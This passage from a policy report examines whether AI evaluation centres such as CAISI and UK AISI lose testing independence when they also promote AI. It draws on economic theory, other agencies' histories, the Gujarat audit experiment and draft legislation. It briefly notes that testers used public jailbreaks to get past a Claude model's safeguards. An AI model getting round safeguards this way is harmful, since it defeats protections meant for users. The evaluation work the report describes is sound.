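| DualChem | Meets them only if CAISSI and Scale manage Scale's ties to developers | Scale probably fails Type A because it supplies developers |
| GSA agreement | Meets them if different staff advise buyers and test models | Probably fails Type A; could meet non-A |
| Singapore's pilot | Depends on each testing firm | Firms that sell or build competing AI fail Type A |
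| Proposed British industry | Meets them if the institute keeps promotion and testing apart | Type A is doubtful; non-A is possible |

Both centres would probably fail to qualify as Type A even without these services, because their governments buy and use AI. Moving the British institute to the Cabinet Office, alongside the officials who spread AI in the public sector, further weakens its case for Type A status. Both centres could realistically aim for Type non-A.

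The rules deal better with commercial ties than with political ones. An assessor can easily establish that Scale sells data to developers, but a minister's wish for AI to succeed is harder to assess, although the laboratory standard prohibits "commercial, financial or other pressures" from compromising impartiality. European Accreditation's *Question on impartiality* tells assessors to object when a laboratory has overlooked or mishandled a risk and there is proof that this affects its impartiality, but informal pressure would rarely leave such proof.

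An accredited laboratory also has to explain its safeguards only to the accreditor, not to the public. Italy goes further, requiring official food laboratories that also do tests for food companies to keep the two kinds of work separate and describe on their websites how they prevent conflicts of interest. NIST and GSA announced their purchasing agreement, but neither said whether the people who advise the buyers will also test the models.

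## Whether promotion weakens testing, judged by theory and other agencies

The evaluation centres are too young and too secretive for anyone to measure directly whether promotion has weakened their testing. But economists have spent decades studying workers and agencies with several goals, and governments have often asked one agency both to promote an industry and to police it. This evidence gives good reason to expect some harm from a dual mandate, but much less reason to think that splitting an agency in two will solve the problem.

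### Why effort moves to the task that is easier to measure

The standard analysis is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The critics thought a flat salary would be better than a bonus based only on what an exam can measure.

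In the model, an agent (the teacher, or an official) decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The list of efforts is *t*, and it costs her C(t). Her principal, the person or body she works for, gets a benefit B(t) but can't observe the effort. The principal sees only performance measures, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is what her effort produces on average and ε is random error. Her pay is αᵀx + β, which is a fixed sum β plus a reward rate α for each measure. The best contract for the two of them together maximises

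B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

given that she will choose whatever effort suits her best under that contract. Here r is her dislike of risk and Σ describes how large the errors are and how they move together. The last term is the cost of making her pay depend on unreliable measures.

Rewarding a badly measured task is therefore expensive. Both tasks compete for the same hours, so rewarding only the well-measured one pulls effort away from the other. This follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's usual assumption that the burden on the agent depends on her total effort, however she divides it. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding the other, and in some cases the best contract is a fixed wage.

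Promoting AI produces results that officials can count, such as agreements signed, companies helped and departments using a chatbot. They can also count tests, but they can't easily measure how hard the testers tried to get a dangerous answer out of a model. A missed danger may come to light two years later, or never. If the head of a centre has to show progress by March, she will be tempted to move a good engineer from a slow biology test to a project that gets AI into schools.

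By the same reasoning, a centre with no duty to promote innovation would still run many quick evaluations if ministers judged it by the number it completed. CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations is a count of this kind, so shallow testing would not necessarily be a result of the dual mandate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that an employer dividing many small tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, even if the two are equally able. This result is probably the best theoretical argument for separating promotion from testing, and it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

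### Why honest agencies still neglect a goal

Civil servants mostly earn fixed salaries, but Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that politicians have cruder tools that work in a similar way to bonuses. Congress can summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, cut its budget or shrink its responsibilities. The president can dismiss its political appointees and block its initiatives. An agency under these pressures will tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones.

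Biber expects this even when industry hasn't captured the agency, and even when its staff want the same things as Congress. Politicians can't be sure what the staff want, so they judge the agency by what they can see. His main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of its other duties. Timber is easy to count, but many endangered species are so rare and secretive that it is hard to tell whether they are recovering.

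Whether promotion weakens testing depends largely on whether the two tasks help or hinder each other. Economists call tasks complements if work on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. An agency should do well when its tasks are complements. In 2023, the British and American governments effectively claimed that testing and adoption are complements, since testing earns trust and trust leads people to use AI.

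Rigorous testing plausibly helps adoption over ten years, but often not over a fortnight. Suppose a centre finds a serious flaw in a model five days before a minister announces that hospitals will use it. Publishing the flaw delays adoption now, but it also gives hospitals a reason to believe the centre's next favourable report. The official responsible for adoption will see the delay in her own figures, but she will probably have left the job before the extra trust raises them.

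### Mixed missions and accountability

Officials may also work hard to build a reputation that gets them a better job later. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models government agencies on this assumption and finds that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives. Incentives weaken further when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure what the agency is really pursuing.

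For example, a centre might publish only two test reports in a year. Its staff could be poor testers, or they could be good testers who spent most of the year helping banks adopt AI. Outsiders who can't tell which is true won't judge them harshly for publishing so little, so the staff lose little by neglecting the tests. CAISI fits the description of a fuzzy mission quite well. In March 2026, AI adoption was first among its focus areas but not among its official duties.

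Dewatripont and colleagues also predict that agencies with several missions will get less autonomy. The White House did tighten its control over the American centre in 2026, but its dispute with Anthropic and the arrival of models that are good at hacking explain that at least as well as the theory does. Dewatripont and colleagues are more encouraging about professional staff, who they say give an agency a sense of mission. NIST's scientists have spent their careers on careful measurement, and many would presumably be ashamed to put their names to a bad one. Their pride may protect the testing better than anything in the centre's mandate, as long as they stay.

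### A worked example: what suspicion does to a test result

Promotion can make a centre less useful even if its staff never alter a result, because readers may think they do. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates for any real centre.

Suppose one model in five is dangerous. A centre's test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If the centre tests 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, and the results are as follows:

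- **Dangerous models:** the test flags 160 and misses 40.
- **Safe models:** the test flags 40 and clears 760.

An honest centre therefore issues 200 adverse reports and 800 clean ones. Of the 800 models with a clean report, 40 are dangerous, so the risk is 5%. Of the 200 with an adverse report, 160 are dangerous, so the risk is 80%. Before the test, the risk for any model was 20%, so a reader learns a lot from either kind of report.

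Now suppose readers believe that officials replace half of all adverse reports with clean ones. They expect 100 of the 200 models with adverse findings to receive clean reports, and 80 of those 100 to be dangerous. Clean reports would then cover 900 models, of which 40 + 80 = 120 are dangerous, so the risk after a clean report is 120 / 900, or 13.3%. The risk after an adverse report is still 80%, because 80 of the remaining 100 models are dangerous.

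A tester who wants to discredit foreign rivals might do the reverse and report a quarter of its clean results as adverse. That adds 200 models to the adverse group, of which 10 are dangerous and 190 are safe. The group now has 400 models, of which 160 + 10 = 170 are dangerous, so a model with an adverse report has only a 42.5% chance of being dangerous.

| What readers believe | Clean reports | Risk after a clean report | Adverse reports | Risk after an adverse report |
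|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centre reports honestly | 800 | 5% | 200 | 80% |
| It turns half of adverse findings into clean reports | 900 | 13.3% | 100 | 80% |
| It turns a quarter of clean results into adverse reports | 600 | 5% | 400 | 42.5% |

If readers suspect a centre of bias, they have reason to doubt only the findings that fit that bias. Those who think it protects its own country's companies can still believe its criticism of them, and those who think it underrates foreign models can still believe its praise of one. This is why CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its American equivalent is convincing.

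Suppose a hospital buys a model only if the risk is below 10%. If the hospital believes that officials suppress a share *s* of adverse findings, it will estimate the risk after a clean report as (40 + 160*s*) / (800 + 200*s*). This is 5% if the hospital believes that officials suppress nothing, and it passes 10% when *s* is about 29%. A centre that hides bad results to speed up adoption could therefore slow it down, at least among buyers who notice. The hospital would also reject a model cleared by an honest centre if it wrongly suspected the centre of suppressing that many findings.

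The arithmetic assumes that officials who suppress a finding issue a clean report instead, but it is easier for them to publish nothing. If a centre never publishes anything about domestic models, the hospital's estimate of the risk stays at 20%, however good the tests were. The maker of a safe model is then worse off than with a clean report from a mildly suspect centre, which would lower the estimate to 13.3%.

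### Carrigan's case for sometimes combining missions

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan tested the common belief that agencies fail because they have conflicting missions. Across a large set of US agencies, he compared those that combine regulation with another major function with those that do only one or the other. The combined agencies generally did worse at meeting their goals. Their employees were also less sure how their work contributed to those goals, which explained part of the gap.

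This is better evidence than a list of scandals, because it includes agencies that never had one. It isn't an experiment, though. Congress may give several missions to agencies whose work is already difficult, and some goals are harder to meet than others.

A later article of his, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. For example, an agency may have to both support and restrain the same company. CAISI's conflict is mild because it supports American developers and looks for faults in their models but can't restrain anyone. The EU AI Office's conflict is stronger because it has to help companies innovate and can also play a part in fining them.

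Despite these results, Carrigan argues that combining missions can be better than dividing them. Two goals may conflict even when work on one helps with work on the other. For instance, an official who helps hospitals use AI learns how models fail on a busy ward, which would help a tester design a realistic test. If the two work in different departments, the tester may never hear about those failures.

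An agency can give its missions separate offices or reporting lines instead of splitting up. This reduces the conflict between the missions but also blocks the exchange of knowledge, which was often the reason for combining them. Carrigan thinks this is why combined agencies still do worse after he accounts for their employees' confusion about goals. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating or ranking missions within an agency can lead to poor coordination or the neglect of a goal.

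After the financial crisis, the US Congress had to decide whether the Federal Reserve should both set monetary policy and supervise banks. Critics thought the Fed might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own policy mistakes. Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, who both chaired the Fed, replied that supervising banks taught it things it needed to know as a central bank. In 2010 Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice chair to give it more weight. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau. The Fed housed and funded the bureau, but the Fed's governors could not review its rules, enforcement or budget. Congress therefore accepted the argument about shared knowledge for bank supervision but not for consumer protection, which seems sensible. The argument for combining AI testing and promotion should also depend on how much the two groups learn from each other.

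### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power and make sure it was safe. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly alleged that its safety rules were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from a meltdown. Congress split the commission in 1974, making the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and the Energy Research and Development Administration responsible for expanding nuclear power.

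This is the clearest example of a legislature ending a dual mandate, and Congress acted without a catastrophe to prompt it. The decision shows that outsiders had lost trust in the arrangement. Nobody knows what the old commission would have done next, so we can't tell how much safer the division made reactors. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, under the new regulator.

Japan's former nuclear regulator is a closer match for centres such as UK AISI, because the duty to promote the industry belonged to its parent ministry. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was in charge of promoting nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdown in March 2011, critics said this arrangement had made the agency less willing to supervise the plants. By August, the government had announced that it would merge the agency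 with an advisory safety commission and put the new body under the Environment Ministry, as Carrigan recounts.

The speed of that decision is a reason to be careful about treating it as evidence against dual mandates. Five months after a disaster, a government needs to show that it has acted, and moving an agency is quicker than finding out why its inspectors missed a problem. Reformers also tend to examine an agency's structure only after it has failed. Agencies with the same structure and no disaster get little attention, so the famous cases may make dual mandates look more dangerous than they are.

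### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected money from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the department announced that it would break up the agency, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) notes. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

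The department moved revenue collection to a new office by October 2010. A year later it split what remained into a bureau for safety and a bureau for leasing and development.

Salazar's explanation sounds obvious, but Carrigan found that it was only partly right. His case study, as a review by the GW Regulatory Studies Center summarises it, treats the agency's two conflicts separately:

- **Safety and revenue:** these teams already worked independently of each other. The department had designed the agency that way in 1982, because people thought that close contact between the two jobs had led officials to neglect revenue. The separation hurt revenue collection most, since the teams couldn't coordinate their work.
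- **Safety and development:** these teams worked closely together, and the risk that officials would sacrifice safety to development was greater. Carrigan traces any neglect of safety to political and public pressure for more drilling during the agency's last fifteen years. The close link between the teams let that pressure through.

*Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary, puts more of the blame on politicians, arguing that the agency did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it rushed the well's permit. It draws on an interview with Chris Oynes, a former director of the agency's Gulf office, who had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But his account fits Carrigan's, and neither treats the agency's structure as the main cause.

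If they are right, splitting the agency removed the route by which pressure reached the safety staff but not the pressure. A senator who wants more drilling can still telephone the head of a separate safety bureau or cut its budget. Separating AI testers from officials who promote AI would have the same weakness if the president or prime minister wanted both jobs done in a particular way.

Carrigan also describes a costly cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them after a scandal, and merge them again when coordination suffers.

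### Aviation

In 1996, Congress removed most of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation but kept its safety work in place. The change came a few months after a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Biber quotes the law as it stood in 2000, under which the agency's head still had to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" as well as the safety of air commerce. In 2009, Biber still used the FAA as an example of an agency with conflicting goals.

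Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft and had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

The crashes came more than twenty years after the change in the law, so they can't show that the change was useless, but they do show that a safety agency can depend on a manufacturer for reasons that have little to do with promotion. Boeing's engineers knew more about the aircraft than the government did, and the FAA didn't have enough people to do all the work itself. AI centres are in a similar position when they ask a developer how its filters work, and removing "innovation" from their mandates wouldn't change that.

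### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work and are safe for their users. It has no mandate to promote weapons. In 1986 Congress gave it responsibility for live-fire tests, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The law also requires it to publish its annual reports to Congress.

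In 2026 the office removed all its public reports from its website, according to Military Times. Readers now need a Defense Department-issued card to read them, even those that had been public for years. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

That explanation has some merit, since an AI model can read thirty years of test reports in an afternoon and list every radar that failed in the rain. But secrecy doesn't explain the damage the department had already done to the office. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered large cuts to save money, and the office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The department later proposed a budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, called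 the sequence "suspicious". He expects a planned missile-defence system to perform badly in real tests.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by 26 August. They argued that public reports help get dangerous faults fixed before soldiers are hurt.

This case suggests that a single mission is not enough to protect testing. The office had a narrow job, a legal duty to publish and decades of credibility, yet its host department took away most of its money and hid its reports. That department wants new weapons, much as the Commerce Department wants AI to succeed, so the case is stronger evidence against housing testers in a department that promotes what they test than against giving the testers themselves a duty to promote it. The law did give members of Congress something specific to complain about. CAISI had no comparable legal duty to publish in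 June, when the White House stopped its reports.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) has a comparison group, which all these cases lack. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution each year. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

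The sample was 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the measurements. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often too little to pay for them.
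3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, they put 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the repeated measurements put only 19% there. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, whereas the repeated measurements found 59%. Some auditors had apparently not taken measurements, since they also failed to identify very clean plants.

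The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulates limit, compared with 14% in the repeated measurements.

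About six months after the last audits, researchers found that pollution had fallen too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants cut pollution most, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

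Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence on the bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began in the second year, after allowing for trends, but they didn't randomise the bonus separately.

### What carries over to centres without licensing power

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that incentives change what testers report, but it doesn't show the effect of a dual mandate, because the auditors' conflict of interest was commercial rather than promotional. Governments already pay the staff of AI centres, so developers can't buy a lenient report. However, a developer that can refuse to hand over its next model has some of the power of a factory that can dismiss its auditor.

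Repeat testing is the part of the experiment that applies best to AI evaluation centres. CAISI and UK AISI separately measured the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and got similar results. Each centre was checking the other, much as the engineering colleges checked the auditors. These checks work only on models that both centres can access, and they are stronger if neither centre knows in advance which of its tests the other will repeat.

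It is less clear that better reports would change developers' behaviour. The Gujarat plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the study. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than the clean-up. Neither the American centre nor UK AISI can impose a penalty. Developers have fixed flaws that the centres found, but those fixes may have been cheap. A developer that would have to delay a launch by three months to fix a flaw has much less reason to cooperate, unless the finding reaches its customers or an official with more power. The EU AI Office can threaten a fine, so an accurate test there is more likely to change behaviour, as honest reports did in Gujarat.

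Companies also have less to gain from influencing a centre that has no legal power. An oil company needed a permit from its regulator, but a developer can release a model without UK AISI's approval, so influencing the centre would get it only a more favourable write-up. The pressure on testers may therefore be weaker than it was at the nuclear and drilling agencies.

But suspicion does more harm to a centre without legal power. A nuclear licence lets the operator run the reactor even if the neighbours don't trust the regulator. A favourable report from the American centre has no legal force, so it is useful to a hospital only if the hospital believes it.

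## Proposals for protecting a tester's independence

A hospital has more reason to believe a favourable report on an AI system if nobody who wanted that report could have influenced it. Each of the following proposals would reduce the influence that a developer, a minister or a host department with economic aims has over an evaluation centre. Most would also increase someone else's influence, or leave the testers with less time, money or access.

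### Putting the American centre into law

The American centre's mandate rests on a statement by the commerce secretary, so a later secretary can rewrite it or close the centre. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led much of the House's work on AI, wants to write the mandate into law. He told a hearing that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

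The main text before the House Science Committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The centre would evaluate AI systems from American companies and from "foreign adversaries", a legal term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would sign voluntary agreements to test for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and would help improve protections against attacks such as jailbreaks. It would also support NIST's work on voluntary standards, find out whether companies follow them, and compare American and adversary capabilities.

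This list is narrower than the one Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025. The bill doesn't make the centre the industry's main contact in government, or require it to resist foreign regulation or get more people using AI. The only promotional duty left is to "support activities to ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have required the centre to ensure that leadership itself. An official with that duty would worry about any finding that might make an American company lose its lead. The new wording is slightly better for the testers, who can support American leadership by testing well.

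The bill would also require evaluations of American systems. This may be its most useful provision, because CAISI has published a series of reports on Chinese models since 2025 but none devoted to an American one. However, the director would be allowed, but not required, to publish the results.

The confidentiality clause could even strengthen developers' hold over the centre. The centre couldn't publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no American government, federal or local, could use that information to regulate the related activity. Suppose a developer hands over a model without safeguards, and the testers find that it can plan an attack on a city's water supply. The testers produced that finding, so the clause arguably doesn't cover it, but the company's lawyers would reply that it came from a model the company had provided. The bill doesn't settle the question,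 so a cautious director would probably ask for consent before publishing.

The bill protects the centre from ministers better than it protects the director. A secretary could no longer abolish the centre by announcement, at least until the law expired after five years. But the secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so the White House could still push out a director within a week, as it did Collin Burns. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which would help if NIST or Commerce were holding back a finding, but not if the White House was interfering.

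Some people support the bill for reasons other than independent testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, favours putting the centre into law but wants it to concentrate on standards, which he told the same hearing would "empower the proliferation of this technology". Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, presented the bill as a way to improve cybersecurity while keeping America ahead in AI (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

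### The $20 million ceiling and the bill's prospects

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. This would only permit the spending, and a different committee decides each year how much the centre gets. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts on special high salaries. Babin also wanted more money, but not in a form that would endanger the bill later.

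More money would reduce a centre's practical dependence on developers, because a team with its own engineers and computing power doesn't have to ask a company to set up the test. But a minister can threaten to cut a large budget as easily as a small one, and a centre with a large budget would have more to lose.

By mid-September, none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to combine them into a package for a December vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take office in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Zoe Lofgren is likely to chair the science committee next (Los Angeles Times, *These California lawmakers are positioned to reshape Washington's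 climate agenda*, 2026). She has spent nearly two years trying to get answers from the Commerce Department, so she may want stronger protections than the current text offers.

### Moving the centre to another host

Under the bill, the commerce secretary "may" study moving the centre out of NIST, which is weaker than Transformer's report that the bill calls for such a study. A secretary who is happy with the present arrangement could choose not to conduct one. The study would also cover only two options: moving the centre to another Commerce agency or making it a separate agency within the department. Both would bring the director closer to the secretary but keep the centre in a department whose mission is economic growth.

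Lawmakers who have discussed housing the testers in a different department have mentioned Energy, War and State. Energy has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the testers would gain computing power, but their host would have its own partnerships to protect. The Department of War buys AI models, and in 2026 it was fighting Anthropic in court. State has experience negotiating with other governments, which is useful for agreeing common tests, but its job is to advance American interests abroad.

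Energy looks the best of the three for technical work. But in any move, the centre would lose some of the credibility it gets from NIST's reputation for careful measurement, and good staff might leave while officials argued over offices and security clearances. Transformer doesn't expect the centre to move soon.

### The Great American AI Act and private verifiers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger draft on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and set it up in the Commerce Department, outside NIST. The centre could also charge fees to large developers, keep them in its own fund and spend them without waiting for Congress. This would give politicians less control over its budget. Because the fees would be compulsory,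 a developer couldn't withhold them to punish the centre for a bad report, as it could with voluntary contributions.

However, the draft would write the dual mandate into law more firmly than the smaller bill would. One of the centre's purposes would be to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI. Its director would have 27 listed duties, including helping to list occupations whose workers need training as AI spreads. With that many duties, the director would have plenty of easily counted work to report to Congress before getting to difficult tests, such as those in biology.

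The draft's most ambitious idea is a system of licensed private verifiers, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The centre licenses private organisations after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry.
2. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model (here, one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations) each hire a verifier, which audits them twice a year.
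3. The developer has to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the developer restricts this access in any important way, the verifier describes the restriction in its report.
4. The verifier reports to the centre, which can order another audit, refer the matter to the attorney general or revoke the verifier's licence.

The draft would give verifiers a legal right of access, so they would not have to rely on developers' goodwill, but it would not extend that right to the centre's own testers. It would also let developers choose and pay their verifiers. In an experiment in Gujarat, auditors working under the same arrangement reported that polluting factories were clean. The draft tries to limit this problem by making verifiers disclose their funding and by letting the centre order a second audit to reproduce the first. It could borrow more from the experiment,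 for example by having the centre assign verifiers at random and pay them from developers' fees.

The draft's definition of adequate safety creates a less obvious problem by requiring even private verifiers to do part of the promoter's job. Under that definition, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a model might speed up cancer research but might also, with a small probability, help someone kill thousands of people. Besides testing how well the model's safeguards work, a verifier would have to estimate how much good it will do. The most detailed figures on the benefits will come from the company selling the model.

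Transformer adds that the draft wouldn't force developers to carry out a verifier's recommendations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the trade union federation AFL-CIO were among the critics of its three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. The draft failed mainly because of the dispute over state laws, so its failure is weak evidence about support for verifiers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed mandatory third-party testing that month.

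The two sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. The provisions on verifiers went into the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. By December Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, the danger that UK AISI's directors described to the prime minister in November.

### Outside assessors for the classified tests

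Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA help set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody with the right expertise is outside this process to catch mistakes. The Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA also help build the benchmark, so the director doesn't write the standard alone. But if the benchmark misses a model that is good at attacking power stations, the director would have to notice an error they helped make.

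The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict work for outsiders, so they don't depend on developers for income. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check a cloud service for federal use.

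The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. A regional bank could then find out why a larger rival got a new model two months earlier.

Another assessor would take time and money. The federation thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon, but two extra weeks is a lot when the government has a model for at most 30 days. The plan would deal well with dependence on developers, and fairly well with a host's economic aims, since the Defense Department has no duty to increase AI sales. It would offer much less protection from ministers. The Pentagon made deep cuts to its own weapons-testing office in 2025, and it could end an assessor's contract with less controversy.

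### A legal basis for UK AISI

British proposals have concentrated on access to models. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee said it was concerned that the institute hadn't been able to test some developers' unreleased models, and asked the government to name any company that refused access. The government could do this cheaply and without legislation, but it would work only on companies that mind bad publicity in Britain.

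The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, went further the same year. It wanted the government's testing institute and regulators to have legal powers to obtain models, training data and documentation, and to stop the release of models that looked too unsafe. It argued that Britain could make this access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. It also wanted to connect the testing institute to the regulators, so that someone with legal authority would act on its findings.

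In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law that would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning a public body that manages itself day to day. Within a year he had signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Britain still has no such law.

Kyle promised two remedies, which address different problems. A power to compel access would make the institute less dependent on developers. But it might also delay launches in Britain and reduce goodwill from companies that ministers want to invest there, which probably explains part of the delay. The power also wouldn't have helped much in September 2026, when the pressure to withhold models came from the White House.

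Arm's-length status would protect the institute from ministers and from a host that wants growth, but it might also make the institute easier to ignore. Its directors now have a technical chief who advises the prime minister, and their warning in November reached him and then the public. He might not have read the same letter from a more distant body, although that body could have published it without asking permission.

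### Fixed terms for directors

A fixed term would let a director publish an unwelcome report without worrying that she will soon lose her job. Neither of the two American texts includes one. A term alone is weak protection, though. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but the president can dismiss them at any time, and Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

The law would therefore also have to limit the grounds for dismissal, for example to misconduct or neglect of duty. This is difficult in the United States, where the Supreme Court has since 2020 narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from removal by the president. A more modest rule could require the commerce secretary to explain a dismissal to Congress within a week. It wouldn't prevent the dismissal, but it would make an excuse such as "in the onboarding process" harder to use.

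Britain has a stronger model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, its official economic forecaster. The Treasury pays for it and would often prefer more optimistic forecasts. But under a 2011 law, the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without a parliamentary committee's consent, and the office has a right to the government information it needs. Parliament could give the director of UK AISI the same protection without moving the institute far from ministers.

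A fixed term makes a poor director hard to remove, and AI changes fast enough that a good choice in 2026 could be a bad one by 2029. A term of three or four years would probably be long enough. A fixed term also doesn't keep the post from sitting vacant. The American centre had no permanent director for months after July 2026, so a useful law would set a deadline for appointing a replacement and stop the head of the host agency from serving as acting director indefinitely.

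### A duty to publish

A legal requirement to publish protects a director's independence better than permission to publish. If she is only permitted to publish, someone above her can ask her not to, and she can't answer that the law gives her no choice.

The American centre has published this kind of report before. In November 2024 it released its pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). The evaluation disclosed that testers had used publicly known jailbreaks to get answers that Anthropic's safeguards should have blocked. A month later the centre published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Both companies kept working with the centre and later renegotiated their agreements. This is good evidence that publishing a partner's faults doesn't necessarily end its cooperation, although the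 stakes were lower with the models of 2024.

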